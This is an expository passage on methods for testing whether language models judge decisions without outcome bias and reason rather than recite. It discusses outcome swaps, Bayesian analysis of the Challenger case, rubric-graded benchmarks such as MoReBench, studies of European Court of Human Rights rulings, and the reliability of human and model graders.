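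Some lessons were reasonable advice that the next session misapplied. In one, Qwen 3.8 Max advised that if one backup tool failed, the next step should be to try the other in the same run. The next session took this as a reason to start a new run with the worse tool. By contrast, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote in one lesson that a single failure was "expected variance (roughly 1 in 8 runs)" and recommended keeping the better tool.

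The experiment shows that a chance result can affect some models' later choices through what they write about it. It tests the lessons models keep in memory, not their verdicts on historical decisions. No model was asked whether the earlier choice had been sound, so a model could have switched tools and still considered the first choice right. The clean results for three models are therefore encouraging, but they don't show that those models would judge the decisions behind a lost shuttle or a failed company without outcome bias.

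### When an outcome is fair evidence

An obvious objection to this design is that outcomes can be evidence about decisions. If a surgeon's patients keep dying, it would be foolish to ignore the deaths. A single outcome can also be informative, and we can use Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, to work out when it is.

Take the sample log again. If we start out thinking that every success rate is equally likely, the best estimate of a tool's success rate is

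(successes + 1) / (runs + 2)

That gives 203/242, or 83.9%, for the better tool and 146/242, or 60.3%, for the worse one. One more failure lowers the better tool's estimate to 203/243, or 83.5%, which is no reason to switch. But if the better tool had only 4 recorded runs, 3 of them successful, its estimate would start at 4/6, or 66.7%, and one failure would lower it to 4/7, or 57.1%. Switching would then be correct. The original choice would still have been sound, because 66.7% was the best estimate available when the agent made it.

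An outcome can also be evidence about the decision itself, if the account leaves out something the decision-maker did. Suppose a surgeon was supposed to check for an allergy, and the file doesn't mention whether this happened. A reviewer thinks there is a 70% chance that the surgeon checked. Patients die in 2% of operations after a check and in 10% without one. If the patient dies, the probability that the surgeon checked becomes

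(0.7 × 0.02) / (0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.10) ≈ 32%

If the patient lives, the probability that the surgeon checked becomes about 72%. A fair reviewer would therefore rate the surgeon's conduct much lower after a death and barely higher after a survival. In an outcome swap, this would look exactly like outcome bias. But if the file states that the surgeon checked, the probability is 100% whatever happens to the patient, so the reviewer can't justify different ratings this way.

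A subtler version of the objection applies even to a complete file. A reviewer may not be sure what the evidence in it meant. Suppose the reviewer can't tell whether some engineering charts pointed to a 1% or a 20% risk of disaster, and thinks the two equally likely. After a disaster, the probability that the risk was 20% is

0.20 / (0.20 + 0.01) ≈ 95%

A reviewer who also believes that a competent engineer could have seen the true risk in the charts can reasonably conclude that the people in charge should have seen it. A language model that is unsure of its own engineering knowledge could reasonably conclude the same.

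The tester can block both routes by recording everything the decision-maker did and stating the risk, as Baron and Hershey did with their 8%. Any outcome shift that remains is then very hard to justify. However, the model no longer has to work out the risk, which is the main task in many real decisions. It may be worth running the test both with and without the stated risk. If the shift disappears once the file states the risk, the model was probably using the outcome as evidence of the risk. If the shift persists, the model has an outcome bias.

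The Challenger accident was fair evidence that something was wrong with the shuttle and an excellent reason to investigate, but the case against the managers depends on what was known before the launch. If the shuttle had broken up because of a flaw that nobody could have detected, the loss would have been just as terrible, but it would have been very weak evidence that they had made a bad decision.

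### Why the swap fails on famous cases

If a tester tells a model that Challenger landed safely, the model may treat this as an error or a hypothetical, because its training data contains many accounts of the disaster. It may then rate the launch that actually happened. Leaving out the outcome doesn't help, since the model can supply it from the same accounts.

The resulting error makes models look less affected by hindsight than they are. Suppose a model would rate the launch 5 out of 7 if it had never heard of the accident, but rates it 2 because it has. If that knowledge has the same effect in every version, the model gives a 2 whether the ending is good, bad or left out. The outcome shift is then zero and the model passes, even though hindsight lowered every rating by three points.

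Asking the model whether it knows the real outcome is not a safe way to choose cases. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Nie, 2026) tested models on 2,226 dated facts about the American economy, share prices and interest-rate decisions. GPT-5 claimed to know 38% of the answers but got 76% right. It was right on 61% of the facts it said it didn't know, when guessing would have scored about 27%. Telling the models to answer as of a past date removed most of their claims to know the answers but didn't change their accuracy.

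If a case is disguised well enough that the model doesn't recognise it, the model can't fall back on the real outcome and has only the ending the tester gives it. The tester could end the racing version of the Challenger decision with a blown engine, with a good finish, or at the moment the owners decide to race.

Both endings have to be believable. In the version of that case with the full temperature chart, engine failure is almost certain, so a good finish would suggest the chart was wrong. A risk of failure of perhaps one in five works better, because neither success nor failure would be surprising. Nakayashiki's better tools failed in 7% to 20% of runs for much the same reason.

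The tester can then compare the model's ratings of the disguised and undisguised cases. If a model gives the decision to race a 5 when the story has no ending, but gives the Challenger launch a 2 on the same evidence, the three-point gap is a rough estimate of how much its knowledge of the real case affects its rating. Part of the gap may come from the accepted opinion of the launch, and part from the difference between risking a crew and risking a sponsorship. The tester can reduce the second part by moving the story to another setting where lives are at stake, such as a ferry captain deciding whether to sail. The comparison is needed because passing on disguised cases shows only that a model can disregard an ending it has just read, and an ending repeated throughout its training data may be harder to disregard.

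## Grading the reasons instead of the verdict

Swapping outcomes can show that luck doesn't affect a model's verdict, but the verdict may still rest on poor reasons. A tester can grade the reasons with a rubric, a list of considerations that a good answer should raise and weigh. Experts write a rubric for each case and give every item a weight. A person or another model then marks which items the answer covers. The verdict counts for little or nothing in the score, so the method suits decisions that competent people disagree about.

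A short rubric for the Challenger launch might look like this:

| The answer... | Weight |
|---|---|
| notices that the chart leaves out the flights without damage | +3 |
| asks which side has to prove its case | +3 |
| weighs the danger to the crew against the cost of waiting | +2 |
| treats 24 earlier flights as proof of safety | −2 |

An answer handles a positive item correctly by including it and a negative item correctly by avoiding it. The score is the weight of the items handled correctly, divided by the total weight, ignoring minus signs. Suppose a model criticises the chart, weighs the danger to the crew and avoids the last mistake, but never considers the burden of proof. Its score is

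(3 + 2 + 2) / (3 + 3 + 2 + 2) = 70%

It could get this score whether it recommended launching or waiting.

### Reasoning or a copy of it

Models learn arguments as well as verdicts from their training data, even though an argument is longer and seems harder to memorize. A model's answer to a moral case can look the same whether the model is reasoning about the case or reproducing reasoning it has read. Haas and colleagues call this the facsimile problem in *A Roadmap for Evaluating Moral Competence in Large Language Models*, published in Nature in February 2026.

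The philosopher Joshua May, who co-wrote the paper, explains it in UAB Reporter (2026), a university news site. He distinguishes moral performance, or giving appropriate answers, from moral competence, or giving them because of the considerations that matter. Models' training data includes the moral test questions that experts devised for people and commentary on the answers, so good results on those questions show only performance.

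New questions don't fully solve the problem, because a model can imitate both a particular argument and a general way of arguing. Scientific American describes a study that compared GPT-4's advice with that of Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the New York Times's ethics column. Students, ethics experts and people recruited online rated the two sets of advice about equally useful. The dilemmas were new to GPT-4, but it had been trained on many of Appiah's earlier columns. One of the researchers, Christian Terwiesch, said it had learned to "pretend to be Dr. Appiah".

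Haas and colleagues propose adversarial tests that an imitator is likely to fail. Some use situations that hardly anyone has discussed, such as a man who becomes both father and half-brother to a child through artificial insemination. A model that relied on familiar patterns might object to incest without checking whether the usual reasons against it apply. Other tests change some details that should affect the verdict and some that shouldn't. For example, lying to a spouse is usually wrong but may be fine when planning a surprise party, and the day of the week should make no difference. The researchers also want each scenario run in several wordings and formats, because models have given opposite answers to the same question in multiple-choice and open-ended form.

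### A thousand dilemmas with rubrics

The largest test of this kind is *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025; revised June 2026). Fifty-three people with training in moral philosophy, most with doctorates, wrote 23,018 rubric items for its 1,000 scenarios. Each scenario has at least 20 items, weighted from −3 to +3, and a second expert reviewed every rubric. In some scenarios a person wants advice, for example on whether to eat an unappealing meal that a friend has cooked. In others an AI agent has to decide for itself. The researchers keep half of the scenarios private so that models can't train on them.

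The grader scored the models' thinking traces, the text that a reasoning model writes before its final answer. Some companies release only summaries of these traces, so for their models the grader used the summaries. The table shows the average results for 14 models, all from 2025.

| What the items check | Share handled correctly |
|---|---|
| Identifying the relevant considerations | 52.7% |
| Reasoning clearly | 53.6% |
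| Weighing considerations against each other | 47.9% |
| Giving helpful guidance | 50.1% |
| Avoiding harmful advice | 81.1% |

The overall scores correlated only weakly with the models' results in mathematics, coding and general reasoning (−0.245 to 0.216). Smaller models often beat larger ones from the same company, perhaps because they wrote more. When Chiu and colleagues adjusted the scores for length, the largest model came first in four of the five model families where it hadn't before. A rubric score depends partly on how much a model writes, because a longer answer is more likely to mention something on the rubric.

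To test whether the rubrics favoured particular verdicts, experts wrote arguments of about 500 words for 30 of the scenarios. One group's best arguments scored an average of 0.53, and another group's arguments for the opposite conclusions averaged 0.55. The difference was not significant, which is good evidence that a well-argued answer can score equally well on either side.

Those averages also let us compare the models with humans. The models handled about 53% of all the items in the table correctly. If the experts' scores are on a scale from 0 to 1, philosophers who were trying to argue well did no better than the models, and the models' results would look much less disappointing. The comparison is uncertain because the formula printed in the paper runs from −1 to 1, and on that scale 0.53 would mean handling about three-quarters of the rubric correctly.

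### The dispute over the scores

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that the low scores come from the test more than from the models. An answer to a dilemma normally develops one line of thought, so leaving out a consideration doesn't mean the model can't identify it. Zhu and Lazar therefore had the models write rubrics, as the philosophers had. For 100 of the cases, rubrics by Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro contained 83.6% to 89.0% of what was in the human ones.

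Four small, older models did almost as well, scoring 81.2% to 86.2%. Mistral 7B, a model from 2023, beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, although its ordinary answers to the same dilemmas scored only 54.1%. Zhu and Lazar conclude that even small models know most of the relevant considerations. That may be true, but we can't learn much about how well these models reason from a measure on which they are nearly equal. Listing considerations is also the part of the task where memory helps most, since anyone who has read enough ethics columns knows to mention honesty, consent and the people affected.

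The models' rubrics also contained 2.26 times as many unique points, meaning points missing from the other side's rubrics, as the human rubrics did. About four-fifths of that surplus came from points about practical framing and admitting uncertainty. The human rubrics had slightly more unique points about consequences, harms and benefits (917 to 878). GPT-5.4, whose own rubrics had the largest lead, helped identify which points were unique.

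Their last argument is about how the philosophers worded the items. The instructions said that an item should describe something most good answers would include, whatever position they take. GPT-5.4 classified 44% of the items as breaking this rule and rewrote them, and Gemini 3.1 Pro checked the changes. The average score for 13 models then rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

Some of the original items seem unfair because they combine two demands or require the answer to make its point in a particular way. But making an item more general also makes it easier to satisfy with a stock phrase. If "notices that the chart leaves out the flights without damage" becomes "considers the quality of the evidence", a model can satisfy the item without looking at the chart. After the rewrite, Qwen 3.5 9B, a small model, scored 89.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.2. Either small models reason about morality almost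 as well as large ones, or the rewritten items no longer distinguish between them.

Specific rubric items are better at detecting recited reasoning, but they may penalise a good argument that the philosopher hadn't thought of, so testers have to compromise on how specific to make them. Zhu and Lazar are right that the original scores don't show that models reason badly, but the revised scores don't show that they reason well either. They also say that a rubric can't establish whether the reasons produced the judgment or whether the argument holds together.

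### Finding the facts that matter

Written dilemmas, like invented cases, usually contain only what their author considered relevant. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, reviewed 69 papers and found that tests mostly check whether a model agrees with people about such carefully chosen scenarios, so they don't test whether it can notice what matters.

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, split moral competence into five skills:

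- identifying the morally relevant features of a case
- deciding how important each one is
- explaining why each one matters
- combining these reasons into a judgment
- recognising what further information to ask for

Their first experiment used 12 published scenarios. Members of the public and six models answered questions about each, and 590 other people compared the answers in pairs without being asked which verdict was right. No model did significantly worse than the human respondents on any skill. GPT-4o had the largest advantage, at identifying relevant features, but the researchers estimated that people would prefer its answer to the human one only about 58% of the time. The human answers were better than average, because the researchers had chosen the best of four to six for each scenario.

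The second experiment used 12 newly written scenarios that mixed relevant facts with irrelevant ones. This time several models did significantly worse than people at picking out the relevant facts. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may not have the same weakness.

The scenarios in the second experiment were both new and cluttered, so we can't tell how much each change contributed. The models may have memorized discussions of the published scenarios, or the clutter may have made the new ones harder. A tester could separate the two effects by adding irrelevant details to the old scenarios and removing them from the new ones, which would give four sets to compare.

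### Using a court's reasons as the answer key

Courts publish their reasons as well as their rulings, so testers can compare both with a model's. For *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) collected 30 recent European Court of Human Rights judgments on freedom of expression. The Court asks four questions in such cases: whether the state interfered with someone's expression, whether the law allowed the interference, whether it served a legitimate aim, and whether it was necessary in a democratic society.

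GPT-5.4 received the facts of each case and wrote an assessment and a predicted ruling. Three law students then compared its assessments of 22 cases with the Court's own. They checked whether the model had covered all four steps and rated how thoroughly it covered them.

| Instructions to GPT-5.4 | Steps covered | Thoroughness (out of 5) | Rulings predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic instructions | 96% | 3.95 | 82% |
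| An expert's account of the four steps | 100% | 4.45 | 77% |
| The Court's official guide | 99% | 4.22 | 77% |

Always predicting a violation would also have been right 77% of the time. Better instructions made the reasoning more thorough but didn't improve the predictions. Across 60 rated assessments, the correlation between thoroughness and a correct prediction was 0.08. With so few cases, the true relationship could be anything from weakly negative to moderately positive, but the result doesn't support using correct predictions as a measure of good reasoning.

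Tergek v. Türkiye shows what grading the reasons can reveal. A prison had withheld printouts and photocopies sent to a prisoner, and the Court accepted that staff could not reasonably check large numbers of loose pages for hidden messages, which made them different from published books. GPT-5.4 missed this point in both assessments the researchers examined. It also wrote that the evidence "strongly supports" finding the restriction unlawful, then went on to the next step without drawing a conclusion. Its handling of lawfulness may be partly excusable, because the Court treated the restriction as lawful partly because the parties agreed it was, and the model didn't have their submissions.

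Raina and colleagues chose recent cases because they noticed in early experiments that models memorize cases, especially popular ones, though they give no figures for this. GPT-5.4's training cutoff is August 2025, so about half of the 30 judgments may still have been in its training data. The prompt also revealed part of the Court's reasoning, because it listed the precedents the Court had cited and took the facts from the judgment, which the Court wrote after deciding.

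### Thirteen cases on freedom of assembly

Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kruse (2026), in *Can Doctrine Harness Silicon Law Clerks?*, avoided some of these leaks. They used 13 freedom of assembly cases from the same court and gave the models the factual summary that the Court's registry circulates before each ruling. All 13 rulings came after the training cutoffs of two models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. The researchers also tested four newer models, one at two levels of reasoning effort, and accepted that these might have memorized some of the rulings.

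Other models compared each answer with the Court's reasoning on eight criteria, such as depth of analysis and use of precedent. With only the summary to work from, the models predicted the ruling correctly in 73% of runs. The results for individual models suggest that verdicts and reasons can come apart:

| With only the summary | Rulings predicted correctly | Score for the answer (out of 1) |
|---|---|---|
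| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 0.606 |
| GPT-5, high effort | 85% | 0.747 |
| GPT-4o | 77% | 0.558 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38% | 0.614 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted every ruling correctly and Gemini 3 Pro got most of them wrong, but Gemini scored slightly higher for its reasons. A test that recorded only the verdicts would have ranked Claude far ahead. Claude's training data may have included some of the rulings, so it could have remembered the results but not the arguments. It could also have predicted a violation every time, which would have been correct if the Court found one in all 13 cases.

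Searching the Court's guide to its case law improved both the predictions and the reasons. The best method, which raised accuracy to about 96%, had GPT-5 turn the search results into an outline that each model then used to write its answer. But GPT-5's cutoff is September 2024, so it may have known some of the rulings when it wrote the outlines. The outlines could then have revealed those rulings to the older models, despite their earlier cutoffs. The guide dates from 2025, so a tester would also have to check that it doesn't discuss the 13 cases.

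Engel and colleagues found that better reasons were only weakly associated with more accurate predictions. If we took one correct and one incorrect prediction at random, the correct one would have the higher quality score about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Part of this difference may come from the grading, because the graders compared each answer with the Court's opinion, and an argument for the opposite result will naturally resemble that opinion less.

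### Arguing the losing side

A model with a search tool can look up a published opinion as well as remember it. In *CourtReasoner*, Han, Takashima and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent this by changing the task for 50 American cases. They either deleted a fact and told the model to argue for the court's result without it, or asked for the best argument for the losing side. Lawyers and paralegals graded the answers from 0 to 4 on whether the citations were relevant, whether the model had identified the conditions in each cited rule, and whether the argument was valid.

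The table gives the average scores for argument validity of GPT-4o's Deep Research tool, which searches the web and writes a long report.

| Task | Answers graded | Argument validity |
|---|---|---|
| Original case, winning side | 50 | 3.08 |
| Most important fact deleted | 15 | 2.65 |
| Second most important fact deleted | 15 | 2.63 |
| Least important fact deleted | 15 | 2.69 |
| Original case, losing side | 50 | 2.25 |

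Han and colleagues say that performance falls when important facts are missing. For this tool, though, deleting the least important fact lowered the score almost as much as deleting the most important one, so something other than the missing fact probably caused the drop. When they deleted a fact, they also told the model not to cite the original case or copy the court's method. The model may therefore have scored higher on the original cases partly because the published opinion helped it, but 15 answers per deletion are too few to confirm this.

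The losing side's lower score also has two explanations. The court's opinion contains ready-made arguments for the winner and usually rejects the loser's, so a model that relies on it will struggle to argue for the loser. Or the losing side may have had a weaker case. Split appeals, like those that Suttle and Lillis chose, would make a better test. The dissenting opinion should postdate the training cutoff and be unavailable to the search tool, or the model could copy its arguments.

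### Are reasons harder to recall than verdicts?

For obscure cases, the reasons are probably harder for a model to recall than the verdict. The verdict is a single fact, and a model that has only partly memorized it still has a good chance of naming the winner. Reproducing the argument takes much more detail. In the freedom of assembly study, models without access to the guide showed knowledge of the general principles but scored very poorly on citing specific precedents.

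Famous decisions are different because people repeat the reasons as often as the verdict. Every item with a positive weight in the Challenger rubric above appears in the Presidential Commission's report or in writing based on it. A model that had memorized a summary of that report could get a perfect score. The problem is hard to avoid because the experts who write a rubric for a famous decision have usually read the same commentary that is in the model's training data, and they will list the points made there.

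A model can use a remembered method of arguing on cases that nobody has written about, which it can't do with a remembered verdict. GPT-5.4 covered the European Court's four steps 96% of the time without being told what they were. It had evidently learned them in training, which is fine because lawyers learn them the same way. But the model also has to apply the steps to the facts, not only write a paragraph under each heading. Most of the students' criticisms were about how it applied the steps.

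### Moral ventriloquism

In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) argue that models have learned how mature moral reasoning sounds without learning to do it. They call this moral ventriloquism and attribute it to alignment training, in which developers reward a model for answers that people find helpful and ethical.

Thirteen models answered six classic dilemmas, and other models sorted more than 600 of the answers into Kohlberg's six stages of moral development. Reasoning at the lowest stages is about avoiding punishment or pursuing one's own interests, at stage 4 it is about following rules, and at the top two it is about abstract principles such as rights. About 86% of the models' answers were in the top two stages, compared with about 20% of people's. Only 10% of the models' answers were at stage 4, where about half of people's are. Model size and prompt wording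 made little difference, and the average stage for each dilemma was between 5.28 and 5.61.

This shows that models talk about principles far more than most people do. It is weaker evidence that they don't reason from those principles. A moral philosopher might also appeal to principles in all six dilemmas, and we wouldn't call that ventriloquism. The choice of dilemmas is a bigger problem. In one, Heinz must decide whether to steal a drug that could save his wife. Psychology textbooks use it to illustrate Kohlberg's stages, often with a sample answer for each stage, so the models have probably read what a stage 6 answer looks like. Including some new dilemmas would have shown whether the pattern depends on recall. In the earlier study by Tanmay and colleagues, models did about as well on new dilemmas as on published ones.

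More interestingly, some models gave high-stage reasons for choices that Kasat and colleagues associated with lower stages, which they call moral decoupling. If a model's reasons support one action and it picks another, the reasons didn't determine its choice. But Kohlberg classified people by their reasons, not their choices, since someone at any stage could defend either stealing the drug or leaving it. A low-stage choice is therefore hard to define. It would be more convincing to show readers the reasons alone, ask which choice those reasons support, and count how often the model chose something else.

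Kasat and colleagues describe their claim about alignment training as a correlational inference, not a proven cause. They also admit that the claim may be circular, because developers reward the same kind of language that Kohlberg's scheme ranks highest.

Even when the reasons match the choice, the model may have made the choice another way and written the reasons afterwards, as some of the forecasts with clean reasoning traces suggested. In the freedom of expression study, GPT-5.4 used between 1,700 and 3,600 tokens of hidden reasoning per case on average, which the graders could not see.

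### Disagreement among graders

Grading thousands of answers by hand is expensive, so most of these studies used models as graders. On *MoReBench*, two human experts agreed well about whether an answer had covered an item (a kappa of 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The best model grader scored an F1 of 77 out of 100 against the human marks. Chiu and colleagues used a slightly worse one because it cost about an eightieth as much.

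Grading errors affect good answers more than mediocre ones. Suppose a grader marks 20% of items wrongly, in both directions. An answer that handles 90% of the items correctly will seem to handle

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%

while one that handles 50% will still score 50%. A difference of 40 points shrinks to 24, and the better model looks mediocre.

Overall ratings are less reliable than marks for individual items. In the freedom of expression study, the three students' ratings for thoroughness were within a point of each other 87% of the time. But they gave nearly every answer a 4 or 5, so their ratings would often have been that close by chance. After correcting for chance, their agreement was only 0.09. Three model graders agreed with each other more (0.41), but their ratings correlated with the students' average at only 0.16 to 0.33.

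Raina and colleagues conclude that model graders are consistent but not valid substitutes for people. The claim about consistency is fair, but the claim about validity is harder to establish with human ratings this noisy. If agreement among individual students is 0.09, the average of three students' ratings has a reliability of about 0.23, and even a perfect grader would correlate with that average at only about √0.23 ≈ 0.48. The best model grader's correlation of 0.33 is not far below that. The models may be poor graders, but a study would need more consistent human ratings to show it.

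Other results also suggest caution about relying on a single grader. On *CourtReasoner*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores for argument validity correlated at 0.81 with the experts' scores when GPT-4o argued the losing side, but at zero when it argued the winning side. People disagree about arguments too. The human experts gave GPT-4o's winning-side arguments the same score 76% of the time. In the first experiment by Kilov and colleagues, an average of 72% of raters preferred the more popular of two answers, compared with the 61% to 64% expected if the 8 to 12 raters per comparison had each tossed a coin.

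Graders can agree that an answer covers a rubric item without agreeing that the item belongs in the rubric. A second philosopher edited each *MoReBench* rubric, but two philosophers working separately might have produced quite different ones. Testers could check this by having several experts independently write rubrics for the same case, then grading the answers against each. If the ranking of the models changes with the rubric, the test is measuring agreement with the rubric's author.

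### Making recited reasons wrong

A tester can detect recited reasons by editing the case so that the usual ones no longer apply. For example, the tester could add the undamaged flights to the engineers' chart in the Challenger file. The best-known criticism of the launch decision, that the people on the call looked only at flights with damage, would then be false. The edited rubric should give that criticism a weight of −3 and give +3 to an answer that uses the full chart. A model that recites the Commission's findings will then lose points for a criticism that the original rubric rewarded.

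The verdict stays the same in this version, since the full chart strengthens the case against a cold launch. A test that graded only verdicts would give the model the same mark whether or not it had read the new chart. Changing the rule on the burden of proof would work the same way, and the model would get credit for noticing the rule and arguing about whether it is a good one.
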